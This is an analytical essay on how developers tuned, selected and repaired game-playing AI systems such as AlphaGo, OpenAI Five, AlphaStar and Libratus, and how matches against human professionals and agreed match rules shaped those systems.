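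The versions OpenAI chose between later that week differed much less in strength. After Arteezy's games, OpenAI updated the separate model that handled creep blocking, an opening manoeuvre in which a hero slows its own soldiers by standing in their way. That added one TrueSkill point, and further training before SumaiL's match added two more. If the 2017 scale was like the later one, two points correspond to a win rate of about 58% against the previous bot. The bot of 11 August, which played Dendi, won 60% of its games against the bot of the day before. A match of two, six or ten games against a professional is far too short to detect gains of this size.

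### AlphaGo's choice of network

AlphaGo's search relied on a policy network to propose moves worth examining, and by 2015 DeepMind had two candidates. One was trained only to imitate strong human players. The other started as a copy of the first and improved through self-play. When the two played each other without search, the self-play network won more than 80% of the games.

Silver, Huang and colleagues nevertheless used the imitation network in the search, because AlphaGo played better with it. They suggested that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Suppose three moves look about equally good. A network that puts nearly all its probability on one of them plays well by itself if it is usually right, but when it is wrong, the search spends most of its time on the wrong move. If the network spreads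 its probability over all three, the search can find the best one.

DeepMind also used the self-play network to generate training games for AlphaGo's value network, which estimated who was winning. AlphaGo played better when the value network had learned from these games than when it had learned from the imitation network's games.

DeepMind kept human habits in the part of AlphaGo that proposed moves because they made the complete program stronger in games against other programs. This shows that imitating people can help a program even when its opponents are machines, but it is not evidence that DeepMind was fitting AlphaGo to human opponents.

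### Tuning the search by self-play

The search also had many numerical settings, such as how much to explore moves it had rarely tried. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind chose them. A version with new settings played a copy of AlphaGo whose settings stayed fixed. With identical settings, the expected win rate is 50%, so a win rate reliably above that is an improvement.

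At first the team varied one setting at a time and played 1,000 games for each value, at five seconds per move. Each value took 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors, so trying five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days. This method would also have missed good combinations, because the best value of one setting often depended on the value of another.

Bayesian optimisation needs fewer games. It builds a statistical model that predicts the win rate for every combination of settings, along with the uncertainty of each prediction, and uses the model to decide what to try next. DeepMind's version chose the combination θ with the highest expected improvement:

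EI(θ) = E[max(f(θ) − f\*, 0)]

Here f(θ) is the unknown win rate with settings θ, f\* is a target, usually the best result so far, and E is the average over the model's probability distribution for f(θ). Suppose the target is 60%. A combination of settings that is certain to win 61% of games has an expected improvement of one percentage point. Another that is equally likely to win 50% or 70% has an expected improvement of five points, because it beats the target by ten points half the time and counts as zero otherwise. The algorithm tests the uncertain combination first, updates the model with the results and chooses again.

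The team played only 50 games per combination, so each result was very noisy. If it had tested 100 combinations that were all as good as the baseline, the best score would have been about 34 wins out of 50, or 68%, by luck alone. Picking the highest observed score would therefore have been a bad rule. Chen and colleagues gave the model the uncertainty of each result and finally chose the combination with the highest predicted win rate. That prediction also draws on results from similar combinations.

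In two rounds of design before the match with Lee Sedol, tuning the search raised the win rate from 50% to 63.2% (94 Elo points) in one round and from 50% to 64.4% (103 Elo points) in the other. The team carried the improved settings into the next version each time, so the gains accumulated.

The paper describes a third figure, 66.5%, in two ways. The abstract gives it as the gain from tuning the latest AlphaGo before the Lee match, but the body attributes it only to a formula for dividing thinking time between moves. The team tested this formula against a version that spent a fixed 30 seconds on every move. The Lee match allowed each player two hours plus three overtime periods of 60 seconds. The best formula spent the most time at around move 150, and AlphaGo's self-play games were usually decided between moves 150 and 200.

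The match with Lee therefore affected the tuning through its time limits. Lee's style of play had no effect on these tests, because AlphaGo always played against another AlphaGo. If some of the new settings worked especially well against AlphaGo's own way of playing, part of the 94- and 103-point gains would have disappeared against a person.

Tuning also affected AlphaGo's design and training data. At first, AlphaGo judged positions by combining the value network's estimate with rollouts, which are quick, rough simulations of the rest of the game. Over time, the optimiser gave more weight to the value network, and the team eventually dropped rollouts. DeepMind also tuned the fast versions of AlphaGo that generated training games at about a quarter of a second per move. Four important versions of these fast players gained between 129 and 300 Elo points. Their games then trained later networks,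 so tuning for win rate also influenced what those networks learned.

### AlphaGo Zero's acceptance rule

AlphaGo Zero made choosing a version of the network an automatic step in training. All of its training data came from self-play games, so DeepMind needed a way to decide which version should produce them. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes that DeepMind also used Bayesian optimisation for the program's settings.

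According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, after every 1,000 training steps the newest checkpoint played 400 games against the best one so far, using 1,600 search simulations per move. If the new checkpoint won more than 55% of the games, it became the best version and took over generating self-play games for training. Otherwise, the old version kept producing the training data while the network continued to learn.

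The 55% threshold makes it unlikely that a checkpoint will replace the current best through luck. A checkpoint exactly as strong as the current best has only about a 2% chance of winning at least 221 of 400 games. The threshold also often rejects small improvements. A checkpoint that would win 53% of games in the long run passes about one time in five, while one that would win 60% passes almost every time.

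People had no part in this procedure. The rule compared a checkpoint only with the previous best version, so self-play bias could affect the choice. As evidence of overall progress, DeepMind (2017) reported that Zero surpassed Master after 40 days of training. This comparison connected Zero to human play only indirectly, through an older program's results.

### Drawing AlphaStar's agents from the league

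Fielding the agent with the best average record can be a mistake in a non-transitive game like StarCraft. For its December 2018 matches, DeepMind instead drew agents at random from the Nash distribution of its league. This distribution assigns each agent a probability of being chosen, such that no agent in the league can beat the resulting mixture more than half the time on average.

In a hypothetical league of three agents, the rusher beats the builder in 80% of games, the builder beats the defender in 70%, and the defender beats the rusher in 60%.

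| Agent | Average win rate against the other two | Probability in the Nash distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Rusher | 60% | 1/3 |
| Builder | 45% | 1/6 |
| Defender | 45% | 1/2 |

The rusher has the best average, but an opponent who expects it every time can play like the defender and win 60% of the games. Each of the three wins exactly half its games against the Nash mixture. The defender gets the highest probability in the mixture, despite its modest average, because it beats the rusher.

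DeepMind drew the agents without replacement, so no agent played twice in a match. A professional who discovered one agent's habit in the first game could not count on seeing it again in the second, which made the five games harder to prepare for. It also means that a 5–0 score is the combined result of five agents that played one game each, and is little evidence of how any one of them would have done over five games.

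The mixture's guarantee also covers only opponents in the league. DeepMind called the mixture the least exploitable set of competitors, but calculated it from games between its own agents. If MaNa had a strategy that no league agent had ever tried, the calculation could not have accounted for it. The Nash distribution gave the most weight to the newest agents, a sign that the league was still finding ways to beat its older members.

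DeepMind trained its agents for another week between the matches with TLO and MaNa. The result against TLO could have affected that week's training, but a 5–0 win reveals few specific weaknesses. DeepMind describes training the agents further in the league, then sampling again from the updated distribution.

### When the largest human samples arrived

A result can influence an agent only if somebody can still change the agent or choose a different one. The table lists the number of human games in several tests and what happened afterwards.

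| Test | Games | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 5 | Five months until the Lee match |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 5 | Nine months until Master's online games |
| Master online, to January 2017 | 60 | Four months until the Ke Jie match |
| OpenAI's 1v1 bot at a public event, August 2017 | Over 1,000 | OpenAI turned to five-against-five play |
| OpenAI Five, August 2018 | 8 | Eight more months of the training run |
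| OpenAI Five against OG, 13 April 2019 | 2 | Nine days until the run ended |
| OpenAI Five Arena, 18–21 April 2019 | 7,257 | One day until the run ended |
| AlphaStar Mid on the ladder, 2019 | 180 | Tests of a version with 17 more days of league training |
| AlphaStar Final on the ladder, 2019 | 90 | No further training of that agent |

Developers had the most time to work on their agents after tests with few games. AlphaGo's first two matches and OpenAI Five's games of August 2018 total 18 games, and developers worked for months after each of these tests. DeepMind also had four months between Master's 60 online games and the next match, but Master won all 60, so DeepMind had no defeat to study.

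The Arena was by far the largest sample, and it came at the very end of training. Berner and colleagues estimate that OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of training computation when it played OG and 820 when they stopped training it nine days later. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.) About 6% of the total therefore came after the OG match. If training ran at a steady pace over those nine days, less than 1% came after the Arena closed.

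The Arena served almost entirely to evaluate this agent. The last change on OpenAI's list of surgeries dates from 5 April, almost two weeks before the Arena opened. The list leaves out minor changes, such as adjusted reward weights, so the team may have made a small repair during the event. But the agent did not train on the Arena games, and the team had hardly any time to make a larger change and train with it.

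OpenAI had a reason not to change the design of a later agent, Rerun, in response to the Arena results. Rerun was meant to test how well the final design of OpenAI Five would do without ten months of surgery, and changing the design would have spoiled the comparison. OpenAI began training Rerun from random parameters on 18 May 2019, and after about two months it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

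Earlier results against humans could more easily have influenced Rerun. It inherited none of OpenAI Five's parameters, but it used the final game environment, network design and code. Berner and colleagues write that these embodied lessons from the original run, without which they could not have trained Rerun. If OpenAI made a choice because of a loss in August 2018 and kept it, that choice would have carried over to Rerun.

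AlphaStar changed in a similar way between its December 2018 matches against TLO and MaNa and its ladder games. DeepMind (2019) reported that the new league was fully automated and started only from agents trained by imitation, with none from earlier experiments. The agents from the December matches therefore passed on no parameters directly, but what the developers learned from those matches could still affect the new league's rules.

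AlphaStar Final played on the ladder after its 44 days of training, so those 90 games could not change it. The 180 games of AlphaStar Mid might have come early enough to affect the final version, but the automated league had no regular step for using ladder results. Their clearest effect was on how DeepMind set up the final agent's accounts and starting ratings. The Register (2019) reported that the three versions ranked in the top 16%, 0.5% and 0.15% of players, with more training leading to a higher rank. The matches against people confirmed the order DeepMind would have expected, but were not needed to choose between the versions.

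A large sample of matches against people can come too late to help one program but still influence the next. At the public event in August 2017, players tried to beat OpenAI's one-against-one bot any way they could, and some succeeded. OpenAI wrote that it could fix those weaknesses much as it had dealt with Pajkatt's wand, but that five-against-five Dota would need a system able to handle strange situations it had never seen. The team was already working on the five-against-five version by then, and it trained OpenAI Five with randomised heroes and items to prepare it for a wide range of human strategies.

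## How a lost game changed the program

When a person beats a program, its developers can work out why it lost, change the training or the code, and test whether the weakness is gone. Published accounts rarely cover all of these steps. A program that trains every day also gets better without such changes, so a later win does not show that the developers learned something from the earlier defeat.

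The evidence that a defeat led to a change is stronger in some of the cases below than in others. A repair is documented if the developers said that the defeat led to it. It is suggested by timing if a change that could have helped came soon after the defeat, but no developer publicly linked the two. If there is no sign of any particular change, the claim that a defeat led to a repair is unsupported.

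### Pajkatt's wand

OpenAI documented its August 2017 repair of the one-against-one bot better than any later repair. After Pajkatt won with an early magic wand on Monday evening, the team added that item build, and nothing else from his play, to its training list. OpenAI called this kind of help "coaching". Some of the bot's opponents in self-play now carried the wand. A bot that attacked them too confidently would lose, and the learning algorithm would make such attacks less likely, so the team did not have to program a response itself.

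It did not report a rematch with Pajkatt, or whether any later opponent tried an early wand. There is some indirect evidence that the repair worked. On Thursday, SumaiL pointed out that the bot had learned to cast razes, its hero's main attack spell, from where its opponent could not see it. A wand gains a charge when an enemy casts a spell in view of its owner, who can use the charges to heal. By casting out of sight, the bot kept its opponent's wand from gaining charges. The developers had not known about this rule, so they can't have coached the bot to use it.

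The bot may have learned to cast out of sight during the three days it spent playing against opponents with early wands. It could also have learned this before then, if some builds on the original list included a wand later in the game. OpenAI did not say when the habit first appeared. Casting out of sight works against any opponent with a wand, including another bot.

### The exploits OpenAI left alone

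Visitors played the bot over 1,000 times that week at The International, Dota 2's annual championship. Some tricks failed, such as distracting the bot by rushing at it with a courier, the unit that carries items from the shop to a hero. OpenAI sorted the ones that worked into three types:

- **Creep pulling.** The player lured the bot's soldiers, called creeps, into chasing him as soon as they appeared, and repeated this with each new wave. Dozens of creeps ended up following him around the map, and with nobody defending it, the bot's tower eventually fell.
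- **Orb of venom and wind lace.** These two cheap items made the player much faster than the bot at the start of the game. He used the extra speed to kill it once and then had to turn that lead into a second kill, which wins a one-against-one game.
- **Early razes.** A very skilled player could kill the bot at level 1 by landing three to five razes in quick succession. Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 MMR managed it.

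OpenAI said it could fix these problems in much the same way as Pajkatt's. That is most convincing for the two items, which the team could have added to the training list. The razes are harder to explain as a missing option, because every copy of the bot had the same spell. Every copy could also pull creeps, but the trick helps only after many repetitions, so a copy that briefly dragged a few creeps around would have gained nothing. This makes creep pulling hard to discover by trial and error. To fix it, OpenAI might have needed to start some training games with a crowd of creeps already chasing a player.

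There is no evidence that OpenAI repaired any of the three before it moved on to the five-against-five game.

The later system may still have benefited. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five's training games randomly varied the heroes' starting speed, health regeneration, armour and several other properties. A copy would therefore sometimes have faced an unusually fast opponent, much like a player with wind lace. Berner and colleagues give robustness to varied human strategies as one reason for this, but they don't mention the 2017 exploits, so the connection is only plausible.

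### OpenAI Five's defeats in August 2018

The five losses in OpenAI Five's major matches all came within 19 days. The first is the least informative because the audience chose the heroes. The program had already won two games against the same team of commentators with heroes it picked itself.

The other four losses were against stronger opponents. On 9 August, OpenAI Five beat Team Secret, a leading professional team, in 17 minutes, then lost two games in 49 and 39 minutes. At The International, it lost to paiN Gaming in 52 minutes on 22 August and to a team of Chinese star players in 46 minutes the next day. OpenAI described paiN as one of the top 18 teams in the world, although paiN was already out of the tournament.

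That month, every game OpenAI Five won was over within 25 minutes, and every game it lost took more than 35. Berner and colleagues describe a style of play that would produce this pattern. Early in training, the program preferred large group fights to collecting resources for later. It won quickly if the fights went well, but if the other team avoided them, it fell behind and could not recover.

OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), published on the day of the program's second defeat at that tournament, reports that OpenAI Five kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. The team planned to train the program further, fix bugs and remove the remaining scripted logic, the hand-written rules that made some of its decisions. It did not blame the defeats on a recent change to the courier rule, although OpenAI Five had trained under the new rule for only six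 days.

"More training" is a weak example of learning from a defeat, because OpenAI Five would presumably have kept playing against itself through the autumn even if it had won both games. The other two remedies depended more on decisions by the developers.

The team had already tried a quicker fix between the two games. Filip Wolski of OpenAI said in The Register's *Game over, machines* that after losing to paiN, the developers lowered the intermediate rewards, the points the program earned in training for things like killing heroes and gaining gold. They hoped this would make it focus more on winning, but OpenAI Five lost again the next day.

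That second loss is a poor test of the idea, because the program had little time to learn from the new rewards and faced a different, possibly stronger team. At that month's pace, a day of training produced about 900 new versions of the parameters, and the run had already produced nearly 90,000. The Register described the program's play as less jittery and more aggressive than on the first day, but the change of opponent could also explain that.

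OpenAI may not have kept the new rewards. Berner and colleagues write that they set the reward function once, at the start of the project, and made only minor tweaks when the game changed. Wolski's adjustment was either temporary or small enough to leave out of their account.

The approaching tournament had affected training before any of these repairs. In the last few days before the event, the team suspected that OpenAI Five was not yet as good as the best humans and gambled on changes that might bring a surprising improvement. The team repeatedly changed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Berner and colleagues list the episode among the project's "bloopers" and conclude that human intuition under time pressure is a bad way to choose such settings.

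### The retest in October

OpenAI Five next played a professional team on 5 October 2018 and beat Team Lithium 3–0. Two of the games used preset lineups from The International, and the program was still playing version 7.19 of Dota 2, as it had against paiN and the Chinese team. The match was therefore a fairly close retest under the August conditions, against different opponents. In January, the first of OpenAI Five's four wins over SG Esports also used a preset lineup from The International.

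The two October games with preset heroes lasted 49 and 48 minutes. OpenAI Five had lost all its long games in August, but now it could win them. It later won a 38-minute game against OG. Berner and colleagues say that as the program improved, it began to give more of its resources to its strongest heroes, and to avoid fights and collect resources when it was behind. They describe this as moving closer to human play. That doesn't mean the program became especially good at beating people, because both habits should help against any opponent that survives the first half hour.

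The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. Between the end of August and early October, OpenAI Five's training produced about 39,000 new versions. The team also gave it a much larger network, more heroes to play with and one new piece of information about the game, and the team may have fixed bugs. All of these changes went into one training run, and nobody repeated the run with any one of them left out.

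### What OpenAI changed during the run

Berner and colleagues published a table of 16 dated entries for the whole training run. The first only marks the start, and the other 15 contain 25 separate changes. Sorted by their main purpose, the entries look like this:

| Main purpose | Entries | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1 | Training began on 30 June 2018 |
| New release of Dota 2 | 3 | Versions 7.19 (17 August), 7.20 (20 December) and 7.21 (5 April) |
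| Fairer match conditions | 1 | A single courier, and no more information that a human player could not have (18 August) |
| Larger network | 1 | Twice as many units in the memory layer (26 August) |
| More heroes, items or actions | 4 | More heroes (27 September), the bottle (12 October), the divine rapier (28 November), and buyback and using healing items on teammates (14 December) |
| Better information only | 6 | Timers, stock counts, item cooldowns and details about spells and units (3, 19 and 24 October, 7 November, 10 December and 23 January) |

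None of the entries names a match or an opponent. Berner and colleagues give three general reasons for the changes. The team learned from its experiments, it gradually added parts of the game after starting with a simple version, and Valve kept releasing updates. OpenAI Five had to play the current version to compete with people, so the team would have needed to install the updates whether it won or lost.

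Most of these changes required surgery, and surgery alone does not make a program stronger. Suppose that part of the network turns a list of inputs x into outputs y = Wx, where W is a table of learned weights. To add new inputs, such as a timer, OpenAI extended the table with zeros:

Ŵ = [W 0]

The weights on the new inputs start at zero, so at first the network plays exactly as it did before. If a timer is useful, further training moves its weights away from zero. Surgery can therefore give the program what it needs to correct a weakness, but the program must still learn the correction through self-play.

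The enlarged memory layer in OpenAI Five's network looks more like a response to the defeats than any other change. This layer, called an LSTM, carried information from one moment of the game to the next. Three days after the loss to the Chinese team, OpenAI doubled it from 2,048 units to 4,096, and the network grew from about 44 million parameters to 157 million. The usual method of starting new weights at zero did not work here, because the new memory units would have received the same updates and stayed identical. The team instead gave them small random weights, choosing the largest ones that did not noticeably lower the program's TrueSkill rating.

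The timing is the only evidence that the defeats led to this surgery. More memory could well help a program that loses long games, but OpenAI did not mention a larger network when it listed its next steps on 23 August, and the team may have begun preparing the surgery before the tournament.

The timer added on 3 October is a similar case. It showed OpenAI Five when Roshan, a powerful monster that guards a valuable item, would return to the map. According to The Register, the program lost two towers while fighting Roshan in the second game at The International. This may have prompted the timer, but the timer may equally have been one of the many pieces of information the team added that autumn, including timers for other monsters three weeks later.

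Buyback, the option to pay for a dead hero's immediate return, is a more plausible example of a change prompted by a loss. A hand-written rule made this decision until 14 December, when OpenAI gave it to the network. After its defeats, the team had announced three remedies, one of which was to replace scripted logic, but nobody said that a poor buyback had lost the program a game in August. The team had also been replacing scripts since the start of the project, so it might have replaced this one anyway.

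The change was difficult because the network at first used buyback worse than the script had. When OpenAI switched over all at once, the program adapted its whole strategy to games in which both teams misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped. The team then introduced the change gradually, slowly raising the share of training games that used it from none to all. If the program's rating fell along the way, the team went back and tried again more slowly.

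The change to buyback can't explain the first wins of the autumn, because OpenAI Five beat Team Lithium ten weeks before that change. In August 2018, OpenAI planned to remove the remaining scripts, but it never finished. When the program beat OG, hand-written rules still bought items, controlled the courier, and chose which items a hero kept ready to use and which abilities it improved. Berner and colleagues believe the program could have become stronger without these rules, but they saw no reason to continue removing them once it was beating the best players.

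OpenAI may have made other repairs, because the table leaves out reversed surgeries and minor changes, including improvements to the scripts. If paiN had exposed a mistake in the courier script and OpenAI had corrected it that night, the table would not show the correction. "Bug fixes" were among the announced remedies, but Berner and colleagues list none that followed from these games.

### Lane assignments

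Developers can also find a weakness by watching self-play, without waiting for a person to beat the agents. OpenAI noticed that its agents tended to move as a group of five in a single lane, one of three paths that connect the two bases, and fight whoever approached. This worked in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two lanes.

The team knew from ordinary Dota strategy that heroes usually do better when they spread out. In training, it began to assign each hero to randomly chosen lanes and subtract 0.15 points for every second the hero spent elsewhere. Winning a game earned five points, so before OpenAI's other adjustments to the rewards, about 33 seconds outside the assigned lanes would cancel out the reward for a win.

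The developers introduced lane assignments as a sensible fix for a fault they understood, and the program went on to beat the world champions. But when they later compared training with and without lane assignments, the rule made little difference. If they ran this comparison on the same small scale as most of their other tests, it covers only early training, and the rule may have helped more later on. The final program still moved its heroes between lanes more often than people do.

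The same doubt applies to the changes that followed the August defeats. The story of the lane rule would have been just as convincing without the comparison, and OpenAI published no such comparison for the Roshan timer or buyback. The only evidence for the larger memory layer, too, is that the program improved after the team installed it.

### Fan Hui's games with AlphaGo

DeepMind got a professional's view of AlphaGo's weaknesses even though the program had won. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, an encyclopedia article about the 2016 match, reports that Go experts found errors in AlphaGo's play in its five games against Fan Hui in October 2015, particularly a lack of awareness of the whole board. Fan later said that stress had cost him his confidence and that he had begun to make mistakes, so he may have failed to exploit some of AlphaGo's errors.

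Fan Hui then worked with DeepMind and helped test AlphaGo. Before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Fan told a reporter that Lee would face a much stronger machine than the one he had played. In July 2016, Fan spoke on DeepMind's behalf at the European Go Congress, according to American Go E-Journal's *Fan Hui 2P* (2016).

DeepMind's main papers on AlphaGo don't name a position or type of mistake that he discovered as a tester, and they don't attribute any change in training to him. These papers therefore don't support the claim that his test games led to a particular repair, although he may well have influenced the team in ways it never wrote down.

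The improvement he noticed could have other explanations. On DeepMind's rating scale, the version that played Lee was 595 Elo points stronger than the one that had played Fan Hui. The AlphaGo Zero paper says that the newer version had larger networks, trained for longer and ran on faster processors. Its value network had also learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself, instead of games played by the policy network without search. Any of these changes could have corrected errors that Fan Hui and other experts had pointed out, even if no one was trying to fix those errors.

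### The fourth game against Lee Sedol

Lee won the fourth game on 13 March 2016, after losing the first three. Fortune reported the result the same day in *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016). AlphaGo was ahead until Lee played an unexpected move in the middle of the board, move 78. AlphaGo then made several odd moves and resigned after move 180.

In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, David Silver said that the team had known about this kind of failure before the match. In about one game in five, AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, a misjudgement of the position that lasted for tens of moves. In games without a delusion, it seemed to play far better than any human, so Silver had predicted a score of 4–1.

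To check his reasoning, suppose AlphaGo has a one-in-five chance of a delusion in each game, loses whenever it has one and wins otherwise. The most likely score over five games is then 4–1, with a probability of 41%. A 5–0 win has a probability of 33%, and all worse results together have a probability of 26%.

DeepMind could learn little from Lee's win about how often AlphaGo failed, but it gained one especially clear example of a failure, from a position that a very strong player had helped to create. Silver said Lee found a sequence that AlphaGo had not predicted. The program's estimate of its own chances then collapsed, and it began to play strangely.

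The match also showed how hard the diagnosis can be. In the third game, Lee set up a double ko, a pair of repeating captures that earlier Go programs had never been able to handle, and AlphaGo dealt with it perfectly. In the fifth game, the developers were convinced that AlphaGo had another delusion, and they realised only in the last few moves that it was judging the position correctly.

DeepMind may have made a specific repair after the fourth game. According to second-hand accounts, Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team said at a university in the Netherlands in June 2016 that the weakness had been fixed, and that the program would now keep its advantage after Lee's 78th move. If so, the team completed the repair and retested the program on the position where it had failed. But the accounts don't describe what the team changed, and a program that handles this position correctly could still have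 delusions in others.

Silver traced the errors to several sources, including the human games that AlphaGo had started from, the search and the learning algorithm. Individual corrections could not have covered them all. In his view, the system had to correct itself through more rounds of reinforcement learning, in which it learns from wins and losses in self-play. If AlphaGo wrongly rates a certain kind of position as winning, it will play on, lose, and lower its estimate for such positions.

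This fix works only if similar positions come up in self-play. Copies of AlphaGo that never played moves like Lee's would rarely reach such positions, just as copies of OpenAI's bot never carried an early wand. More training probably helps fill these gaps in Go, because it also changes which moves the copies try, but it isn't guaranteed to reach every type of position that a professional can create.

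The next well-known version, Master, differed from the one that played Lee by more than one fix. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, Master used the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but its training still started from human games, and it kept the older program's hand-made input features and rollouts. In the interview, Silver said only that the team "increased the power of the system" before the version that won 60 games in a row.

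Silver's account shows that the delusions gave DeepMind a good reason to redesign AlphaGo's training. It is less clear how much Lee's win added, because the team had known about the problem before the match. Silver also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had already thought of the algorithm behind AlphaGo Zero by then, while on his honeymoon, but that the team had been too busy preparing for Lee to try it. The loss therefore did not prompt the idea, though it may have made the work more urgent.

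### Libratus and its nightly updates

In January 2017, a poker program called Libratus made repairs like OpenAI's every night, but its developers did not have to diagnose a defeat first. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built it at Carnegie Mellon University. Over 20 days, it played 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals who specialised in the game. In this two-player form of poker, some cards are hidden, and each player may bet any amount up to all the money they have left.

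Players can bet any amount, which makes the game far too large to solve completely. As Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), Libratus first played against itself, without records of human games, to compute a strategy for a simplified game with only a selection of bet sizes. They called this strategy the blueprint. In the early betting rounds, Libratus mostly followed the blueprint and rounded any bet size missing from it to the nearest one it included. Later in the hand, it computed more precise strategies as it played.

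Rounding does little harm if an opponent bets $101 and the program responds as if the bet were $100. But if the opponent bets $150 and the nearest known sizes are $100 and $200, the right response may be quite different from the response to either. A player who notices this can keep betting that size.

Libratus looked for such gaps in the following way:

1. During the day, it recorded which bet sizes its four opponents used in the first betting round.
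2. In the evening, it selected a small number of sizes, giving preference to those that opponents used often and those that were far from any size in the blueprint.
3. Overnight, it computed a strategy for responding to each of them.
4. In the morning, it added the responses whose calculations had settled down sufficiently.

From then on, the program used the new strategy whenever an opponent chose one of the added bets or a bet close to it, according to Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus*, a short description of the system.

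OpenAI did something similar for Pajkatt's wand. In both cases, people revealed an option that was missing from the program's practice, the option was added, and the program computed its own response. The human bets determined which parts of the game Libratus would analyze, but they did not supply the correct responses, and Libratus did not learn to imitate them.

Brown and Sandholm differed from OpenAI mainly in having made the decisions in advance. OpenAI had to watch a game, notice the wand and decide to change the list. Libratus applied a fixed rule every night, using about 6,000 new hands. It could analyze a bet without first losing a hand to it or determining why the professionals had chosen it.

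Such a rule suits poker, where the gap between a $150 bet and the nearest known bet size is easy to measure. Developers had no equally simple way to measure the gap between creep pulling and normal Dota, or between Lee's 78th move and the moves AlphaGo predicted, so they had to recognise those gaps themselves.

Libratus used the professionals' bets to look for holes in its own play. Brown and Sandholm describe the resulting fixes as universal, meaning that they work against all opponents. They deliberately did not teach Libratus to attack its opponents' mistakes. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Sandholm explained that a program that does so becomes vulnerable if the opponent changes strategy.

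Libratus won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a fixed bet that one player must make before seeing any cards), and it beat each of the four professionals individually. It is unclear how much the nightly updates contributed. Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus, with and without its method for refining strategies during a hand, against an earlier poker program, but they report no comparable match with the nightly updates switched off. The professionals were also learning throughout the 20 days, so a change in the program's winnings over time would not show how much the updates helped.

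One part of Libratus did come closer to adapting to particular people. In one type of update, Libratus computed its response to a new bet while assuming that the opponent could also choose a standard bet size, so the response didn't rely on the opponent always making the new bet. A second type left out the standard alternative. Brown and Sandholm call this riskier and say it could even be seen as exploitative, because the response might work well only against someone who favoured that bet. To limit the risk, they let Libratus use these strategies only against an opponent who chose that bet size most of the time.

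## How match rules agreed with players changed the agents

A program connected directly to StarCraft II can issue tens of thousands of actions per minute and read every visible part of the map at once. A person plays with a mouse and keyboard and sees a small part of the map on the screen. In Go the players take turns, so the ordinary rules and a clock are enough for a match. For StarCraft and Dota 2, developers also have to decide how fast the program may act, what it may see and which parts of the game to include. Vinyals and colleagues write that no notion of fairness in such matches is universally accepted.

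These decisions affect which strategies are good. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* notes that StarCraft is carefully balanced so that it does not favour just one strategy, but that balance assumes human speed and precision. If a fragile unit survives only when its owner pulls it back at the right moment, it is a risky choice for a person but a good one for a program that never mistimes the retreat. David Choi, who worked on AlphaStar's interface at DeepMind, gave a simpler example in his 2020 master's thesis. Even if the pieces move in the same way, chess without a time limit becomes a problem of brute-force search, and chess with a limit of one microsecond becomes a contest in writing efficient code.

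In self-play, a speed limit applies to both sides of every training game. If unlimited speed makes the fragile unit unbeatable, every copy of the agent will build it and rarely practise against anything else. A speed limit that developers adopt to make a match fair can therefore change what the agent learns in training, months before the match.

### Ten wins in December 2018

AlphaStar beat TLO and MaNa 5–0 each under conditions that DeepMind later tightened. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map, Catalyst. The agents received a list of units and their properties directly from the game. The list covered the whole map at once, except for anything the agents' own units could not see, and DeepMind compared this to playing with a zoomed-out view. TLO and MaNa had to move a camera to get the same information.

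DeepMind argued that the agents had no advantage in speed. The agents averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. They also shifted their attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, about as often as the two professionals did.

The announcement described the matches as free of "any game restrictions". The Escapist objected that the terms were "overwhelmingly in favor of the AI". The two claims are partly about different things, since DeepMind had not removed any units or buildings from the game, whereas The Escapist was comparing the conditions under which each side played.

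### The dispute over speed

An average of actions per minute (APM) doesn't show how fast an agent acts in a battle. *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarised an analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen, who found that AlphaStar had exceeded 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time and 1,500 for fractions of a second. At 1,000 APM, a player makes about 83 actions in five seconds. A program can act that fast in a decisive fight, stay almost idle for the rest of the minute and still have a modest average.

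The human players' average action rates were misleading as well, because people often repeat a command many times when once would do, a habit called spam clicking. Five days after its announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

Pietikäinen also proposed a cause for the bursts. AlphaStar had started by imitating human replays, so it might have picked up spam clicking and been unable to unlearn it. According to Boing Boing's summary of the argument, DeepMind would then have had to loosen the speed limit to allow for useless clicks, and the agent would have learned to use the extra actions for superhuman control. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that DeepMind would also have had to leave the limit high after the useless clicks had turned into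 useful ones. No evidence from DeepMind's training confirms the theory, but the bursts occurred whether or not it is correct.

A tactic that needs 80 precise actions in five seconds can become popular in a league where every agent can perform it. A human opponent then faces a tactic that they can neither copy nor answer at the same speed. A reader replying to Boing Boing's *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all* thought the agents could not have built their strategies on a speed advantage, because every opponent in the league was equally fast, but that only rules out an advantage over other agents in the league.

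### MaNa's win over the camera prototype

After the ten games, DeepMind trained two new agents against the league. One kept the full view of the map, while the other had to choose where to point a camera and could see details and act only within the camera's view. After a week of training, the camera agent was almost as strong as the other and had passed 7,000 MMR on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, well above the level DeepMind gave for MaNa. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won in December because of better decisions rather than its click rate, reactions or view of the map.

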